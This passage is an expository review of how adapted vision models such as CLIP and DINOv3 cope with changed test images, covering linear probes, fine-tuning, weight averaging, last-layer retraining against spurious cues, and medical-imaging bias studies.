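People often use an adapted model on images unlike those used to adapt it. They may apply a satellite classifier trained on North America to Africa, or give drawings to a model trained on photographs. The adaptation images offer little guidance in such cases, so the predictions depend on what the base model learned in pretraining and how much of that survived adaptation.

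### Ten changed test sets

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory of feature distortion on ten pairs of datasets. They adapted a model to one kind of image, then tested it on more images of that kind ("familiar" images) and on images of a changed kind. The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images. The base model for ImageNet was a CLIP transformer, and for the rest it was a ResNet-50 pretrained in one of several ways.

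On familiar images, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and a linear probe 82.9%. On changed images the probe was ahead, with 66.2% against 59.3%. The individual results (%) were:

| New images | Changed test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 |
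| 30 broad categories, such as fruit | Other members of each category | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| 17 animal groups, such as bears | Other species in each group | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Satellite photos of North America | Satellite photos of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | Sketches | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photos chosen because they fool classifiers | 27.8 | 45.7 |
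| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, with paintings, sculptures and cartoons | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| Sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |

The last three rows account for most of the average gap. On the other seven test sets, the probe led by an average of only 1.2 points. Full fine-tuning did better on the two close replicas. The choice of method therefore matters much more for some changes than for others.

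Training the head first and then the whole network did best on average, with 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on changed ones. It was the best method, or within the margin of error of the best, on all ten changed test sets. The head-first stage takes little compute because the encoder is frozen.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether full fine-tuning had run too long. They stopped it at the point where it did best on the changed test images, which wouldn't be possible in practice. It still reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for a probe tuned in the same way.

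In the linear theory, fine-tuning doesn't move the features of unfamiliar inputs at all, but in a deep network they can move nearly as far as those of familiar inputs. On the animal photos, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of changed images by 0.0167. When the head was trained first, the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009. This large drop supports the idea that a good starting head protects the encoder. The small difference between familiar and changed images is weaker support for the theory's exact mechanism.

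### When full fine-tuning does better

The advantage of a frozen encoder depends on good features. Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal test with an earlier self-supervised model, MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning then did better than the probe on both familiar images (96% against 92%) and changed ones (71% against 66%), because it repaired faults in the encoder that the probe left unchanged.

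Whether full fine-tuning beats a probe also depends on how much the test images differ from the training images. On CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat the probe by almost ten points, since features fitted to CIFAR-10 work just as well there.

Kumar and colleagues expected the probe's advantage on changed images to grow as base models improved. Results with DINOv3 point in that direction, though they are for LoRA rather than a probe. When Yu and colleagues further processed the test photos, the LoRA versions of their detector for altered photos lost less accuracy than the fully fine-tuned versions.

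*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of frozen, pretrained vision transformers. As the new task's data became less like the pretraining data, probes on the final layers got worse, while those on intermediate layers held up better. When the difference was large, the best features came from just after the activation step in an intermediate layer's feedforward network. A team with unusual images can therefore try several layers before deciding that the encoder has lost a detail, though it will need some extra labelled images to choose between them.

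### Averaging the old and new weights

A network has the same set of weights before and after full fine-tuning, so it is possible to average the two versions. The method, known as WiSE-FT, computes

*θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_base + α θ_tuned*,

where *θ_base* are the base model's weights, *θ_tuned* are the fine-tuned ones, and *α* lies between 0 and 1. It involves no further training. The base model needs a head for the new task too, and CLIP can supply one from the class names.

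For a linear classifier, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores. In the skin-lesion example from the theory, the base model weighted the lesion's outline and pen ink at (1, 2), and the correct weights were (3, 0). If well-chosen new images corrected the model to (3, 0), averaging would give (2, 1) and bring back half of the false association. If instead the original model were correct and biased new images taught it to rely on ink, averaging would halve the error. Averaging therefore helps when the base model is right and the new images are biased, and harms in the opposite case.

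*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) averaged the original and fine-tuned versions of whole networks equally on two tasks. On DomainNet, a collection of photos, sketches and paintings that CLIP already recognises well, averaging improved every fine-tuning method it compared. On iWildCam, a set of photos from automatic wildlife cameras, zero-shot CLIP performs poorly, and the methods did better without averaging.

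Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original still works on a much stronger encoder. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a large DFN model on CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, and then tested it on a separate bird collection. An equal average of the two models raised accuracy on the separate collection from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on CUB-200 went from 91.1% to 91.5%. With a second fine-tuning recipe, averaging raised accuracy on the separate collection from 76.0% to 82.0%. Fine-tuning had apparently not erased the model's wider knowledge of birds for good, since averaging restored much of it.

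Other methods keep the network close to its starting point during training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several. One penalises the image encoder if it stops representing a picture's context as the original CLIP did, and another trains the model to agree with a running average of its own weights. All of them assume that the base model is reliable on unfamiliar images.

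### With eight images per class

The experiments of Kumar and colleagues used at least 20,000 new images. With far fewer, an ordinary linear probe does worst of all. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared methods of adapting CLIP with eight labelled images for each ImageNet class, and tested them on ImageNet and on four changed versions (V2, sketches, A and R). The accuracies (%) were:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the changed versions |
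|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Linear probe, random starting head | 56.6 | 36.8 |
| Linear probe, head starts from class names | 68.5 | 54.2 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the class names | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| Head first, then everything | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Average of weights before and after | 71.2 | 60.6 |

The last three rows come from an earlier paper, whose methods used four of the eight images for training and four for validation. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but the ordinary probe's 20-point deficit is large. The probe's encoder was frozen, so the loss came entirely from the head, which had to learn 1,000 classes from 8,000 photos without using the class names.

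Even a head that started from the class names, once trained on 16 images per class, scored 3.5 points lower than zero-shot CLIP on the changed versions of ImageNet, though it scored one point higher on ImageNet itself. A team that tested only on familiar images would miss the larger loss. The penalised head scored higher than zero-shot CLIP on both, by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on the changed versions.

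These results show a limit to the usual advice to freeze the encoder for robustness. Freezing protects the features, but a head trained on a small set of images can still be unreliable when conditions change.

### Which failures pretraining repairs

Kumar and colleagues compared ways of adapting one base model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied how much pretraining adds to robustness. They used changed images to test 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained models fully fine-tuned on it.

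Among the models trained from scratch, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicted accuracy on the changed images very well. After a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the points fell close to a straight line with slope *a* and intercept *b*. The effective robustness of a model *M* is its height above that line:

*ER(M) = Acc_changed(M) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ordinary(M)) + b)*.

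If models trained from scratch that reach 80% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 68% on the changed images, a pretrained model that reaches 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the changed images has an effective robustness of seven percentage points.

On sketches, some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, none gained more than 1.80 points, even though the largest had a billion weights and learned from two billion image-text pairs. Pretraining on more data does not seem to fix whatever makes ImageNet-V2 harder.

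To find out why, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the changes introduced no new kinds of image (in-support shifts), and two did (out-of-support shifts). They compared a mid-sized transformer trained from scratch with two pretrained ones, CLIP and a model pretrained with labels. They fully fine-tuned each pretrained model from different starting heads.

| Change | New images | Test images | Gain from pretraining |
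|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a colour tint tied to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Near zero |
| Class mix (in-support) | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | Near zero |
| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

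In the first row, the false association between tint and class comes from the new images. The base model had not learned this link before full fine-tuning. Pretraining didn't prevent the model from learning it, because the tint helped it fit the new training data. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which a planted bias passed from the base model to the adapted one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite the tennis-ball experiment of Salman and colleagues as a case where pretraining could make a model worse on unfamiliar images.

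Training the head first, or starting it from class names, didn't help with the two in-support shifts either. CLIP stayed robust to the misleading tint only when it was trained so little that it learned the task poorly.

The near-zero result held when the researchers varied how strongly the tint was linked to the class, except when 90% of the new images had the tint of their class. Pretraining did help then, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that it lets a model learn more from rare counterexamples, in this case the one image in ten that contradicted the cue. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is gradual, since a kind of image that is very rare among the new ones is almost absent.

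### Sorting real images into familiar and unfamiliar

Real changes usually mix both kinds. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photos from images in a changed collection. From the probability it gave to each, they estimated how likely the image was to come from ImageNet relative to the changed collection:

*p_ImageNet(x) / p_changed(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(changed | x)] · [P(changed) / P(ImageNet)]*.

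Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. For sketches and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had far higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. This remained true after the researchers weighted the two groups to be equally difficult.

The evidence has two weak points. The in-support estimates for sketches and ImageNet-R rest on only 162 and 588 images. ImageNet-V2 also doesn't follow the rule, because the method put 8,080 of its 10,000 photos in the out-of-support group, but pretraining barely helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 has more difficult photos of ordinary kinds, in which case the classifier had picked up a difference that doesn't matter for recognition. Pretraining therefore helps on images unlike the new ones only if the base model has learned something useful about the difference.

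With recent encoders too, better pretraining helps mainly on test images that look different from the new training images. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on all of ImageNet and found that SigLIP 2 beat DINOv2 by 1.8 points on ordinary ImageNet and 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, but by 11.1 points on ImageNet-R. DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by about 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on sketches and 13 on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions and places.

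The 55 pretrained models differed in size, training method and data, so comparing them can't show which property of a corpus makes an adapted model robust. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied the corpus itself and tested the fine-tuned models mainly on wildlife-camera photos from iWildCam. The number of pretraining images had the largest effect on robustness, while the choice of classes, the variety of images within them and the source of the images had limited effects. For instance, using a quarter of the ImageNet classes, with four times as many images of each, did not change the fine-tuned models' robustness.

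That finding concerns overall robustness, mostly on one task, so the content of a corpus may still affect particular blind spots. A model trained on a quarter of the classes may learn general features just as well but be worse at recognising something it never saw, and an overall score may not show this.

### Sixty-four faces

If pretraining can supply knowledge about unfamiliar images but can't correct a bias in the fine-tuning images, a team should focus on removing that bias, even if the resulting dataset is small and narrow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model can score well by using gender as a cue but fail on blond men.

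They took 32 photos of women and made an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour. An image-editing model changed the hair, and a mask discarded any changes it made elsewhere, such as to eye colour or skin tone. The resulting 64 images have the same mix of ages, hairstyles and backgrounds among blond women as among the others. Every photo shows a woman, so gender can't predict hair colour either.

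Fully fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave worst-group accuracy barely above the trend for models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning it on the 64 images gave high accuracy both overall and on the worst group. Models trained from scratch on the edited pairs were also robust, but needed many more images to become comparably accurate. Unedited photos of women, half of them blond, also gave a robust model, though the edited pairs worked better.

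The experiment required more than 64 labelled images, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 different sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. A team with only 64 images could not choose its settings this way. It would also need to know which attribute to isolate before editing the images.

The model's success on men depends on the base model, since the fine-tuning images included no men. The pretrained model was more accurate on men than the trend among models trained from scratch would predict from its accuracy on women, so CLIP's features presumably represent hair colour in much the same way for both. If a base model had a strong link between gender and hair colour, fine-tuning it only on women would have done little to remove that link, unlike fine-tuning on the mixed sets that Wang and Russakovsky used.

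### Retraining the head on balanced images

Besides editing photos, another way to remove a bias from a dataset is *deep feature reweighting*, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. This method first fine-tunes the whole network on all the new images, bias included. It then replaces the head with a new one trained on a small balanced set, in which the false cue no longer predicts the label.

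Their main test was Waterbirds, for which researchers had cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so only about 240 of the 4,795 images break the pattern. A second test was hair colour in CelebA. Both used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with these accuracies (%):

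| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| New head on balanced images | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

Group DRO trains the whole network, giving more weight to whichever group the network currently handles worst, and requires a group label for every training image. Deep feature reweighting requires group labels only for the balanced set and gets similar results. Both methods lower average accuracy by a few points, partly because the background is a useful cue for most images in the training mix.

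Retraining only the head works because the network learns to recognise the birds even while it relies on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey images. The first network had therefore learned the bird features about as well, but its head gave too much weight to the background features.

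A new head is much less effective against a bias the base model acquired in pretraining. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture more than shape. When the two conflicted in a picture, an ImageNet ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head for it on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on the same images reached 81.4%, so the new head closed only about a fifth of the gap. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%.

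In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the head improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining images were better balanced than those used in the first stage of training. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for each stage. Earlier studies had found gains even when the retraining images had the same bias as the training set, but those gains came largely from methods that balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first model got wrong. A team that sets aside a random tenth of its biased photos to retrain the head should therefore not expect worst-group accuracy to improve.

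Balanced retraining and pretraining correct different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them on satellite images, training on photos from 2002 to 2012 and testing on photos from 2016 and 2017. Some regions also had few training photos, so they scored the model on its worst region. Pretraining and balanced retraining each added some effective robustness, and the two together added the most. Retraining corrected few of the images that pretraining corrected, and the combination corrected most of both sets.

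### How much of the cue remains

A higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a model has stopped using the cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photos of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had coloured patches stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. To build a balanced set of 240 images, the researchers digitally added patches to 60 malignant cases. Accuracy (%) in the four groups was:

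| Group | Ordinary fine-tuning | New head on balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

After its head was retrained, the model detected many more of the cancers but gave more false alarms on benign lesions without patches, which became the group it classified least accurately. Patches still affected its accuracy, which was 13 points higher with a patch than without one on malignant lesions and 18 points higher on benign lesions. One possible reason is that real patches look different from digitally added ones, so the balanced set may have introduced a new cue while removing the old one.

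Heat maps showed that the retrained model responded more to the lesions but sometimes still responded to the patches. Le and colleagues found three kinds of feature in the network. Some responded only to the lesion, some only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and some to both. The new head set 96% of its weights to zero, which removed many of the irrelevant features. But it kept some of the mixed ones, and a head can't use the lesion part of a mixed feature without also using the irrelevant part.

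Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much of the cue gets through. They used images with a handwritten digit next to a small photo. The photo determines the label, and the digit is a false cue that usually agrees with it. To see which part the model relies on, they replaced the photo with one from another image and recorded the change in the output, *E_photo*, then did the same for the digit to get *E_digit*. Their measure is the average over all images of

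*E_photo / (E_photo + E_digit)*,

as a percentage, so a model that ignores the digit scores 100%. The scores were:

| Model | Share of the output's change due to the photo |
|---|---|
| Trained without a link between digit and label | 95.6% |
| Trained with the link | 69.9% |
| The same, with a new head from balanced images | 81.6% |
| The same, with the last convolutional layer retrained as well | 85.7% |
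| The same, with a new pooling layer and head | 95.2% |

A new head removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit. Chew and Wang trace the rest to *global average pooling*, the step in which many convolutional networks average each feature over all positions in the image. Before this step, the same feature responds to the digit in one place and to the photo in another. Averaging combines these responses into one number, and no head can separate them again.

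Their alternative replaces the plain average with a learned weighted average. A small attention module uses each image's features to assign a weight to every position. It is trained together with the head on the balanced images, while the encoder stays unchanged. This method nearly matched the model trained without the false link, and it beat ordinary head retraining across six benchmark datasets.

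A head that reads the positions separately can therefore help with false cues as well as lost detail, but only if the cue is in a different place from the object, as the digit always is in these pictures. A colour tint or the trace of a particular camera covers the whole image, so choosing positions can't separate it from the object.

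## Adapted models in medicine, wildlife monitoring and mapping: which gaps carry over

Teams that adapt a base model to hospital scans or satellite images usually don't know which cue to look for, because they know little about the pretraining corpus and didn't create the gap themselves, as researchers do when they paste digits or coloured patches into pictures. Few studies of real tasks compare base models by training the same layers of each on the same new images, so it is often hard to trace a gap to the base model.

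### Fetal ultrasound

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer saves prescribed views of the fetus, called standard planes, which doctors use to measure growth and look for abnormalities. Three of these planes show the brain and share many structures. The transventricular plane is the easiest to confuse because it has features of the other two.

In *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025), Conti, Rosati and colleagues trained classifiers to tell three brain planes apart. They compared the released DINOv3 encoders with their own, which they pretrained by the same method, without labels, on 188,000 fetal ultrasound images from six public collections.

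Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025), in *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models*, worked with the same Spanish hospital collection but set an easier task, sorting images into six classes such as abdomen, brain and femur. Their own encoder, UltraDINO, learned from 2 million images from Danish pregnancy screening. They compared it with DINOv2 and with USFM, an earlier model pretrained on 2 million ultrasound images of many body parts. The F1 scores (%) for mid-sized encoders in the two studies were:

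| Task | Base model | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six classes | DINOv2, general images | 76.6 | 94.0 |
| Six classes | USFM, mixed ultrasound | 42.8 | 93.9 |
| Six classes | UltraDINO, fetal ultrasound | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Six classes | None (trained from scratch) | – | 84.8 |
| Three brain planes | DINOv3, general images | 53 | 52 |
| Three brain planes | DINOv3 method, fetal ultrasound | 72 | 73 |

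With a linear probe on frozen features, DINOv2 trailed the fetal encoder by more than 18 points on the six-class task. Full fine-tuning on about 5,700 labelled images cut the gap to half a point, so the weakness in DINOv2's features hardly carried over into the fine-tuned model. USFM's frozen features were far worse than DINOv2's, but it was level with DINOv2 after full fine-tuning.

On the brain planes, full fine-tuning did not close the gap. With the frozen general encoder, the F1 score for the transventricular plane was 0.16, because the probe assigned most of these images to one of the other two planes. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.39 but lowered the transcerebellar score from 0.47 to 0.34. The overall score stayed about the same, although Conti and colleagues write that full fine-tuning improved the general model. With ultrasound pretraining, the transventricular plane scored 0.59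 with a frozen encoder and 0.63 after full fine-tuning.

The difference between the two tasks fits the theory of lost detail, since a model needs more new images to relearn a detail when the classes look almost alike. The harder task also had fewer training images, because the brain images are only part of the Spanish collection. Conti and colleagues don't report how many brain images there were, so it's impossible to tell whether a few thousand more would have been enough.

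About 179,000 of their 188,000 pretraining images are frames from sweeps across the abdomen, and only about 1,100 are brain views. Most of the gain therefore probably came from learning what ultrasound looks like, with its speckle and shadows, rather than from seeing more brains. This suggests that the general model lacked familiarity with ultrasound images. Conti and colleagues don't say whether this pretraining began from DINOv3's released weights or from random ones, so the comparison can't show whether general pretraining contributed anything.

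When few labels are available, the base model's advantage remains after full fine-tuning, even on ordinary tasks. Ambsdorf and colleagues also trained networks to outline four structures in the fetal abdomen, using images from a Brazilian hospital and updating every layer. With 20 training images, UltraDINO's outlines had a Dice score of 74.2, compared with 69.1 for DINOv2 and 63.3 for a network trained from scratch. With 942 images, the scores were 79.5, 79.3 and 78.5. The 20-image runs used all the remaining non-test images for validation, so a team with only 20 labels would probably score lower.

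### Which kinds of scan suit general features

In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran frozen DINOv3 encoders on many kinds of medical image. The table gives the best score from up to three sizes of DINOv3, then the score of a specialised alternative. Higher is better for ROC-AUC and Dice, but the last row is an error, so lower is better.

| Images and task | Measure | DINOv3, frozen | Alternative |
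|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | ROC-AUC | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | ROC-AUC | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Chest CT, 18 findings | ROC-AUC | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Lymph-node slides, cancer | ROC-AUC | 0.840 | 0.965 (UNI) |
| Whole-body PET and CT, tumour outlines | Dice | 0.15 | 0.62 (VSmTrans) |
| Electron microscopy, neuron outlines | Variation of information | 1.78 | 0.57 (CAD) |

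DINOv3's general features were good enough for X-rays and CT scans. BiomedCLIP was trained on medical images and text from research articles, but did no better than DINOv3 on one X-ray task and only slightly better on the other. CT-CLIP had the advantage of training on CT scans, but only on about 50,000 of them.

DINOv3 did much worse on tissue slides, electron microscope images and PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining on Instagram photos tuned the encoder to the shapes of objects. That would help with an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, but slides have to be judged by the texture of cells, and PET records metabolic activity instead of structure.

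The slide experiment gives the strongest evidence that the gap comes from the encoder. Every encoder was frozen and fed the same type of head, so the pretraining is the main difference between them. DINOv3 scored no better than a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (0.842), while two encoders pretrained on tissue images both scored above 0.96. The tissue encoders also did better at other hospitals. Heads trained on one collection and tested on slides from centres that had not contributed to it scored 0.932 with either tissue encoder and 0.852 with the ResNet-50.

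The PET and microscopy comparisons are harder to interpret because the alternatives there are networks whose layers all trained on the task, so part of the difference may come from freezing and not from DINOv3's pretraining. The trained heads may also have failed in some runs, since they scored a Dice of zero when they received only the CT half of each PET and CT scan. On a second collection, of head and neck tumours, the smallest DINOv3 reached 0.40 with both kinds of scan, against 0.56 for the best alternative. Liu and colleagues did not fully fine-tune DINOv3 or adapt it with LoRA on any task, so their results show which gaps exist in its features but not which ones adaptation would repair.

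Even where general features work, they can fail to distinguish similar categories. On video frames from robotic surgery, the largest DINOv3 separated instruments from the background with 92% overlap, the best result in the comparison. When it also had to tell the instruments apart, its overlap fell to 64%, while a network designed for that task reached 76%. The same weakness appeared with the brain planes, where the model also had to distinguish things with similar outlines.

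*DinoDental* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv3 with other encoders on ten public dental datasets. DINOv3 was competitive on panoramic X-rays of the jaw, but its advantage was clearest on photographs taken inside the mouth, which are closer to its training images.

A larger general encoder does not reliably fill such gaps. On the lymph-node slides, the small DINOv3 beat the mid-sized one, and Conti and colleagues also got their best score with the general model frozen, 0.60, from its smallest version.

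### Gaps between groups of patients

The studies discussed so far compare average scores. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a chest X-ray encoder performs differently across groups of patients. The encoder's developers had pretrained it on natural images and then on more than 800,000 X-rays, over 700,000 from India and the rest from the United States. They had reported a ROC-AUC of 0.95 for detecting tuberculosis with a head trained on only 45 X-rays, which shows why a hospital might want to use it.

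Glocker and colleagues froze the encoder and trained three heads, one linear and two with several layers, on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from the United States. For comparison they took a standard convolutional network, pretrained on natural images and then fully fine-tuned on the same X-rays. They tested all the models on 38,240 further X-rays, resampled so that the racial groups had the same mix of ages and diseases. For each model they set one threshold that gave a false positive rate of 20% over all patients, and then measured

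*J = true positive rate − false positive rate*

in each group.

For the three heads on the chest encoder, *J* for recognising an X-ray with no finding was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the model's average over all groups. *J* for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative drops, so a head with an average *J* of 0.60 for effusion would score about 0.53 for Black patients. The fully fine-tuned network had much smaller gaps between groups and a higher *J* overall.

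The chest encoder's features also differed more between groups than the fully fine-tuned network's did. Glocker and colleagues compared the sexes and each pair of racial groups along the three directions in which each model's features varied most, which were also the directions that best separated sick patients from healthy ones. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in the chest encoder, and four did in the fully fine-tuned network.

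The comparison does not establish that the specialised base model passed its bias on, because the two models differ in more than their pretraining. The chest model's encoder was frozen while the comparison network's was not, and their architectures differ. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may explain part of the gap. Two further runs would separate the causes. One would fully fine-tune the chest encoder, but its developers do not release its weights, only its features through an online interface. The other, which the study did not try, would freeze the comparison network at its natural-image weights and train a new head on it.

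In the study, training on many new images did not remove the gaps while the encoder stayed frozen, even with the larger heads. Difficult or mislabelled test images can't fully explain the gaps, because the fully fine-tuned network had smaller gaps on the same images. Glocker and colleagues could not trace the origin of the bias because the developers had published too little about the training data. They mention the large share of images from India as a possible cause of the racial differences.

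In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared missed diagnoses between demographic groups. They mainly tested CheXzero, which started from CLIP's weights and was then trained on the X-rays and reports of MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. They used it zero-shot, with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and its negation, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in their false negative rates, or in their false positive rates for "no finding", because both errors label a sick patient as healthy.

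CheXzero matched or beat three radiologists on several findings, with ROC-AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on 666 X-rays, but its gaps by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' gaps. It missed disease more often in women, younger adults and Black patients, and most often in patients in more than one of these groups. The paper's p-values for the comparison with radiologists, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, look far too small for 666 images and three readers. They presumably come from treating resampled versions of the same test set as separate data.

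The Spanish sample is larger, at 39,053 X-rays, but does not record race. Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings there. The gap between women and men was more than five percentage points for 31 findings and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, the gap was more than 20 points for 45 findings. Some of these figures rest on few cases. The largest age gap, 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, comes from 163 X-rays across all ages.

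Yang and colleagues then trained a linear head on CheXzero's frozen features to predict patients' sex, age and race. On 480 X-rays balanced by all three, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for recognising ages 18 to 40 and 0.78 for recognising Black patients. Three radiologists did barely better than chance on race. As with camera traces, this demographic information does harm only if a classifier relies on it. One way to test that is to add the patient's sex, age or race to the prompts. Doing so narrowed the gaps for "no finding" and lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

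CheXzero used no new images, so this audit of a base model can't show what a hospital's own labelled X-rays would change. The gaps could come from CLIP, from the Boston reports or from the wording of the prompts. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a network that was trained on labels and had about the same overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on held-out Boston X-rays, but the label-trained network generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. A hospital that checked fairness only on X-rays like those in the pretraining corpus could have picked the model that was less fair elsewhere.

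### Text in the corner of an X-ray

A model can also score well by using a cue unrelated to the disease. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in models pretrained without task labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

They reconstructed a situation from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had few X-rays of infected patients. They fitted a classifier on 2,992 X-rays, using features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. All 272 COVID cases and 168 of the negatives came from a small public collection on GitHub. The other 2,552 negatives came from an older US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection.

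The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. It classified every NIH test X-ray correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%. On those images it gave a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID, or about ten of 25. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues examined what makes two images similar to the encoder. The similarity of images *x* and *x′* is the product of their features,

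*y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)*,

where *Φ* is the encoder. Their method starts from this number and works back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both scans. This analysis needs no disease labels and no record of where an image came from, so a team can run it before adapting a model.

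The experiment doesn't prove that the false alarms came from the base model, because the classifier could have learned the same shortcut from the new images. Every COVID case came from GitHub and 94% of the negatives came from elsewhere, so any encoder whose features reflected the source of an image would have helped the classifier. The 168 GitHub negatives were counterexamples, but they made up only 6% of the training set.

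A second test gives better evidence, because several encoders received the same new images. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear heads to sort ImageNet photos into eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. Many photos of garbage trucks have a logo in the corner, and many photos of fish include the person who caught it. They then tested the truck heads on photos that all had the logo, and the fish heads on photos that all showed people, with the classes rebalanced. The accuracies (%) were:

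| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Pretrained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

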